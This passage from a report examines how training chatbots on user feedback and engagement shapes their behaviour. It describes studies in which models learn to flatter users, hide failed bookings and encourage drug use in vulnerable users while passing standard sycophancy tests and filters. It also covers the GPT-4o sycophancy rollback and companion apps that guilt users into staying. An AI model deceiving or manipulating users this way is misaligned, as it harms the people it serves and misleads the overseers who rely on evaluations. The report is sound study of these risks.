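Best-of-N selection is a kind of ranking, since it can only choose among responses the model already writes. The other two methods change the model, which changes the responses it writes in the next round.

In the bell-curve model from earlier in the report, E = V + bT, the best of four random drafts averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on engagement. With b = 0.5, that draft averages 0.92 on value and 0.46 on threat. Suppose each round of training raises the model's average response by these amounts and leaves its responses as varied as before. After three rounds, the average response reaches 2.76 on value and 1.38 on threat, which is more of both than a feed gets by showing the top 1 percent of a fixed pool. After ten rounds, it reaches 4.6 on threat, a level that only about one post in half a million had at the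 start.

Real training moves a model less than this and usually makes its responses less varied, so the gains taper off. The gains from value may also run out before the gains from threat. Once a sales pitch describes a product accurately, exaggeration may be the only way left to win more customers.

### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to make these chatbots more engaging. They trained reward models on past conversations and used them to pick the best of four replies. For thirty days, separate groups of new users talked to a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none:

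| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points. Predicting whether people would keep talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least for retention. Asking for a different reply is closer to a complaint about quality than to a loss of attention, so in this test a crude approval signal brought more people back than an attention signal did. Combining the two signals worked best.

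Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in the model's size. Star ratings were less useful, because 84 percent of rated messages had the top rating of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars raised it by about 10 percent.

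Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they came back, but not what the chatbot said to keep them there. The experiments therefore show that a company can raise engagement this way, without showing which weaknesses, if any, the reward model had found. (The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where some of the results should be.)

### Learning whom to manipulate

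*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model says after such training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model. In each round, it talked to simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model, which rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels with KTO, and repeated the process.

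| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
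| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

At first every simulated user rewarded this behavior. That is least realistic for therapy, where many people want to hear hard truths, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users gullible. Even when only 2 percent were gullible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, a model trained with 10 percent gullible users told a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine to take a small hit to get through the week. When the researchers changed only his character traits, so that he no longer seemed dependent on the chatbot, the same model urged him not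 to take any.

The selection rule may help explain why so few gullible users were enough. If these users gave the highest ratings and the program ranked all conversations together, their 2 percent of the conversations could make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

The profiles had described gullible users as easily convinced or overdependent, which made them easy to identify. Williams and colleagues removed that description in follow-up tests, where half the users were gullible. In one test, the only clue was that gullible users preferred red things to blue ones, and the model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use the original description. In another, the two groups had identical profiles, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were gullible. It targeted them imprecisely, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gullible users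 and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. The therapy model trained with 2 percent gullible users scored the same as the original model, because the test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which it misbehaved.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that a booking tool doesn't always fail and that harmful actions don't reliably make people rate a chatbot more highly. Like the simulations in which recommenders shifted users' tastes, the experiments show that a system will learn to exploit a weakness if there is one. They can't show how common such weaknesses are, although the result requires only 2 percent of users to have them.

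### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from published safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

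The second remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The four versions of this filter often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

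The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, it often missed subtler manipulation, even after the researchers specified what to look for. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that the filter let through. A more sensitive filter might solve the first problem. The second is harder because small steps in the same direction can add up to a large change in the model, even if each step looks acceptable.

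### Competing for customers, voters and likes

Williams and colleagues gave their simulated users instructions that favored harmful answers, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave their simulated audience no such instructions. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages at a time. They then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

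The table gives the results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other figures are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and type of content | Qwen: gain | Qwen: flagged | Llama: gain | Llama: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
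| Elections: populist language | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten comparisons show an increase, even though the models had instructions to stay faithful to the source. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

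The paper's summary makes the harm look larger relative to the gains than these results do. It reports that a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, which for Qwen was an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populist language from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points under the same training method. For sales, it pairs a gain of 6.3 points from one method with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing from the other.

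Some of the changes are also very small in absolute terms. The test set had 1,024 news stories, so the increase in Qwen's posts encouraging unsafe acts amounts to about three posts. The study also counts any number that wasn't in the source as "disinformation." This catches real errors, such as a post that changes a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also catch a harmless, correct figure.

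Deception can explain only part of the gains. The share of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures rose by 3.1 points. Even if each of those extra posts went from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win, they would account for at most about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain in win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, the models won mostly by writing more appealing text, and a developer could have removed the invented figures with little loss in win rate. El and Zou also compared trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase in flagged content may come from further training of any kind.

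A repeat of the experiment used an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 18 percent, and populist language by an average of 19 percent. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The performance gains were more consistent, and one carried over to people. In 925 choices by 38 participants, sales pitches from the trained Llama model won 56.2 percent of the time, close to the simulated result. That test covered only sales, and fewer than 3 percent of the pitches contained misrepresentation, so it provides little evidence about whether people fall for deceptive pitches.

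### Training on real reactions

What a model learns from companies' data on real users depends heavily on which reaction it is trained to earn. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. In the most heavily trained version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half. People often send a love reaction as they end a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. A model trained to keep people talking would presumably have learned the opposite from the same users.

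*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions to the public starting in July 2024, and seven of them raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in what Meta calls engagement breadth and 19.4 percent in engagement depth.

These gains came mainly from a reward based on the judgments of trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta found users' behavior too noisy to be the main reward, so it used predictions of whether users would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. Relying on annotators may offer some protection, since they might recognize a trick that would work on a tired user. But they were asked to pick the more engaging reply, not the one that was better for the user. Meta also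 discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor those features, but this kind of filter works only for tricks that someone has already thought of.

Meta has used similar methods to train a model to write advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the model, which learns from a reward model and which Meta tested on its platform.

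### Adding a brake

Some recent work tries to keep the gains in engagement while limiting how a model may achieve them. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as the overuse of features that are legitimate in moderation. As a language model rewrites a headline, one guide model steers it toward engaging wording and another steers it away from clickbait. An editor can adjust the strength of each. A language model applied a fixed list of tactics to write the clickbait examples used to train the guides, so the second guide may miss other tactics. It may also fail to tone down a headline that is frightening but accurate.

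*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The company trains Ash to raise the predicted chance that a user will return, and uses signals related to the user's welfare to limit how Ash does so. It defends training on retention partly by pointing out that people who engage more with Ash improve more on a depression questionnaire. That association could also arise because people who are getting better are more willing to keep using Ash.

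For the love-reaction chatbot, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests maximizing love reactions only among responses that already score high on helpfulness. If the two scores were added together instead, a high enough predicted love score could make up for an unhelpful answer. All three safeguards need a reliable measure of what they are meant to protect, and Williams and colleagues' tests of filters show how a model can find gaps in such a measure.

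### Has any model learned to use threats?

None of these results shows a model learning to use negativity or threat in particular, and no published experiment seems to isolate either. The closest evidence is the populist language in *Moloch's Bargain*, which increased with both models, both training methods and both audiences. In one example, a candidate's statement went from praising him as a defender of the Constitution to warning of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it, which both describes a threat and attacks an out-group. But the test also counted phrases such as "fight for the people", which are rousing but not especially frightening. The result is some evidence that competition for votes favors hostility between groups, but very little evidence that it favors fear.

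Simulated audiences are poorly suited to finding attention biases because, like the AI agents in the audit of X, they have no involuntary reactions. El and Zou asked their simulated users which post they would "like", so even their measure of social media engagement was closer to approval than to attention. Their audience also resembled the public very little, since its members were film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. If a model trained on such an audience didn't become more alarming, that would be almost no evidence about the effects of training on people.

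Simulators built from real behavior may do better. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model to predict how a given user will react to the next item, including what they might write in a comment. The training data is a selection from 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. If the logged reactions contain a bias toward threatening posts, the simulator could learn it without anyone writing it into the instructions. A model trained against the simulator could then learn to exploit both the bias and any mistakes in the simulation.

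Researchers could test this directly with the Upworthy headline trials. They could train one model on the headlines that won and another on headlines picked at random from the same tests, then compare how much fear, sadness and hostility the models' headlines express. The model trained on winners could learn to write sadder headlines, but less frightening ones, since words of fear lowered clicks at Upworthy.

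## Deployed chatbots tuned on user feedback

Companies rarely explain how training on user feedback changed a deployed chatbot. OpenAI did so after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

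OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether its responses are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

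An extra signal can make training favor flattery even when the main signal scores an honest answer higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Training then favors the honest answer if the thumbs signal has less than two thirds of the main signal's weight, and the flattering one if it has more.

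OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because it had changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

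According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Training on approval can therefore worsen negative emotions, as a feed can, but the chatbot does so by agreeing with users who are already angry.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address the mistake it described, but they depend on OpenAI being willing to block a model even when its own metrics show that users like it.

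### The version that brought people back

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), adds a detail missing from both of OpenAI's accounts. Four of the more than 40 current and former employees interviewed for the article said that in A/B tests, users preferred the version that became the April update and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

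If the employees are right, the update improved both an approval signal and an attention signal. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they would return to a flattering chatbot, and users of the updated chatbot reportedly did. OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would work only if people eventually tired of the flattery. The reporting doesn't show whether they would, because it gives neither the size of the increase nor the length of the test.

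The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from March to keep its gains in math, science and coding, even though chief executive Sam Altman had called that version too sycophantic as well.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating default model that some users found cold. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he circulated goals that included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This suggests OpenAI's managers saw a conflict between safety and use. But he also cited severe competition, which could have slowed growth regardless of the chatbot's personality.

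When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, it said that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some protested that the newer model was colder. Their attachment might mean that GPT-4o had helped them or had made them dependent, and usage figures would look the same in either case.

### When users say goodbye

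Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, so they have a more obvious reason to retain users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

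| App | Manipulative replies (of 200) | Shows ads | Sells premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, averaged 37.4 percent. The apps were replying to simulated users after very short conversations, and real users who have talked to a companion for months might get different replies.

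The audit doesn't show that training on engagement produced these replies. A company might write clinginess into a character's instructions, and a model can learn it from romantic fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters shown on the screen, so users' tastes probably helped select them. Chai fits the training explanation poorly because it had the lowest rate of the five, even though its researchers had published experiments on making conversations longer.

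To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterward | Average messages sent afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 |
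| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the polite one. Part of the difference may come from ordinary conversation, where an unfinished remark needs an answer but a polite farewell doesn't. A neutral question would have been a useful comparison.

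Participants then rated how they had felt when they received the reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the unfinished remark. Anger was associated with more messages and more words for every tactic, but not with more time, which suggests short bursts of protest. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings.

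The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. The questionnaire didn't measure politeness, so it may have mattered more than the statistical analysis could show. This is some of the best evidence for the exploitation version of the claim, since people had just said they wanted to leave and the chatbot's reply delayed them. The most effective tactic was a mild tease, which also shows that threats aren't necessary.

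The effect on an average conversation is probably small. In data from two chatbots and an earlier study, people explicitly said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations. If 37 percent of those goodbyes got a manipulative reply, and the mix of tactics in the audit added about 40 seconds each time, the average conversation would last two or three seconds longer. The increase would be larger for people who talk for a long time, since they say goodbye more often.

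The tactics may also drive customers away. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app or criticize it to others. Coercive and needy messages had the strongest effects. A company that tested for both time spent and cancellations might therefore drop the needy messages and keep the unfinished remark, which was neither coercive nor needy.

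### What companies say they optimize for

OpenAI rejects the comparison with companies that sell attention. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

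In the statement, OpenAI excludes dwell time as a measure of success but keeps retention, which also rises when people return out of habit or attachment. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it trains on return visits or only monitors them.

OpenAI also said that it had changed how it uses feedback, without explaining how. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted on a personal website, says GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT presented millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in science or reasoning, so they seem to have become more likable without becoming much more capable. This account is second-hand, and OpenAI has not published the underlying comparison.

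### Advertising arrives

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees and postponed advertising to focus the company on improving ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, that it would begin testing ads within weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the company had extended them to 89 countries by October. Ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan.

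OpenAI introduced the ads with a set of principles. PPC Land quotes its promise that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and will put users' trust ahead of revenue. OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from health, mental health and politics, and that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. In a March update on the pilot, it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That was at most ten weeks after the first ads, and the advertising experiments at Pandora and LinkedIn showed that users can take far longer to adjust.

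If advertising revenue influenced a chatbot's training, it could bias the answers even when ads appear separately on the screen. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust answers from a model trained to earn money from ads. Nothing public shows that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way. But OpenAI is looking for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), and these could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

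### Do subscriptions reward usefulness?

The companies can reasonably reply that a subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, while every message uses computing power that the company pays for. A chatbot that solves a problem in one answer is therefore cheaper to run than one that takes an evening. People who use a chatbot for work will also notice if it wastes their time or praises bad code. OpenAI says people subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT helps them.

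Revenue figures support part of this. In August 2026 OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, about 2.5 percent of its total, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. ChatGPT also shows ads mainly when someone seems to be shopping, so a long conversation about loneliness earns little advertising money directly. It could earn some indirectly if the person comes to rely on ChatGPT and later asks it which mattress to buy. Advertising's share of revenue may grow, although an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Werbegeschäft von OpenAI wächst* thought OpenAI might miss its 2026 advertising target of $2.5 billion.

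The argument about work is weaker for ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers and the economist David Deming analyzed 1.5 million conversations and found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later, TechSpot reports. The figures exclude developers and companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, according to Fast Company Middle East, so they understate work use of the models as a whole. Much of the use outside work was for practical guidance, finding information and writing rather than companionship, and a useless answer is easy to notice in those tasks too.

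Subscriptions also give companies an incentive to hold on to users, because customers have to keep renewing. A customer who renews out of attachment to a chatbot is worth as much to the company as one who renews because it is useful. Replika and Character.ai showed no ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet they responded manipulatively to 29 percent of goodbyes. The three apps with ads averaged 43 percent. This difference is consistent with the companies' argument, but five apps are too few to establish a pattern, and Chai, which had ads, had the lowest rate.

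The timing of OpenAI's targets also counts against the reply. The company set its goal of 5 percent more daily users in October 2025, months before it showed its first ad. Evidently it still cared how often people came back while it was selling subscriptions, perhaps because investors value growth and free users may later pay.

OpenAI's handling of break reminders is more ambiguous. OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but that the idea lapsed for months. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, which is a legitimate reason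 to hesitate. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### Less flattery, by OpenAI's count

OpenAI says that GPT-5 is more than two thirds less sycophantic than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. In outside tests, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence.

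So a company can reduce sycophancy through training, even in a product whose users reward it. It is less clear how far the improvement extends, because a two-thirds drop on a test shows improvement only in the kinds of conversation tested. The small models that Williams and colleagues trained passed standard sycophancy tests even though they manipulated vulnerable users. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It now reports that newer models follow its policies in about 99 percent of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model.

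### Rules on companion chatbots

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, operators must tell users they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. They also need procedures for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

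California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) explains that the law covers chatbots that can meet social or emotional needs and excludes most customer service tools. Operators must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law firm Jones Walker's *AI Regulatory Update* (2025) notes that people harmed by a violation can sue.

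These laws require disclosure and crisis procedures but don't restrict what a company may train a chatbot to maximize. For users under 18, a second New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, bans flattery, sycophancy and emotional appeals, and forbids optimizing for engagement in ways that override a chatbot's safeguards. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026).

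Enforcement could be difficult. A policy analyst told the Associated Press (2026) that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. A companion's message begging a teenager not to leave would seem to be an emotional appeal, but the tactic that kept adults talking longest, a message that the companion has "one more thing" to say, may not be.

A California law signed in September 2026 takes a simpler approach for children. Unless a parent changes the settings, companion chatbots will have to limit children to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and switch off push notifications, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). A time limit caps the harm from any engagement trick, even if no one has identified it, but it also cuts off children who are using the chatbot well.

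### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has never published how much weight the thumbs ratings had in the April update, how large the A/B results were, or what it now rewards. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require training the same model with and without them, and only OpenAI has the data and the model to do that. The companion apps disclose even less, so outsiders can see a chatbot press users to stay when they say goodbye, but can't tell whether the behavior comes from a reward, an instruction or the original training text.

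Incidents are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Such cases can show that something went badly wrong, but some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had crises anyway. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, but without a comparison group, this rate can't show what ChatGPT caused.

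Courts may force OpenAI to disclose some of the missing information. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that lead users to trust it. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told The Verge that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Training records from these cases could show whether OpenAI directly rewarded return visits or only observed that they rose.
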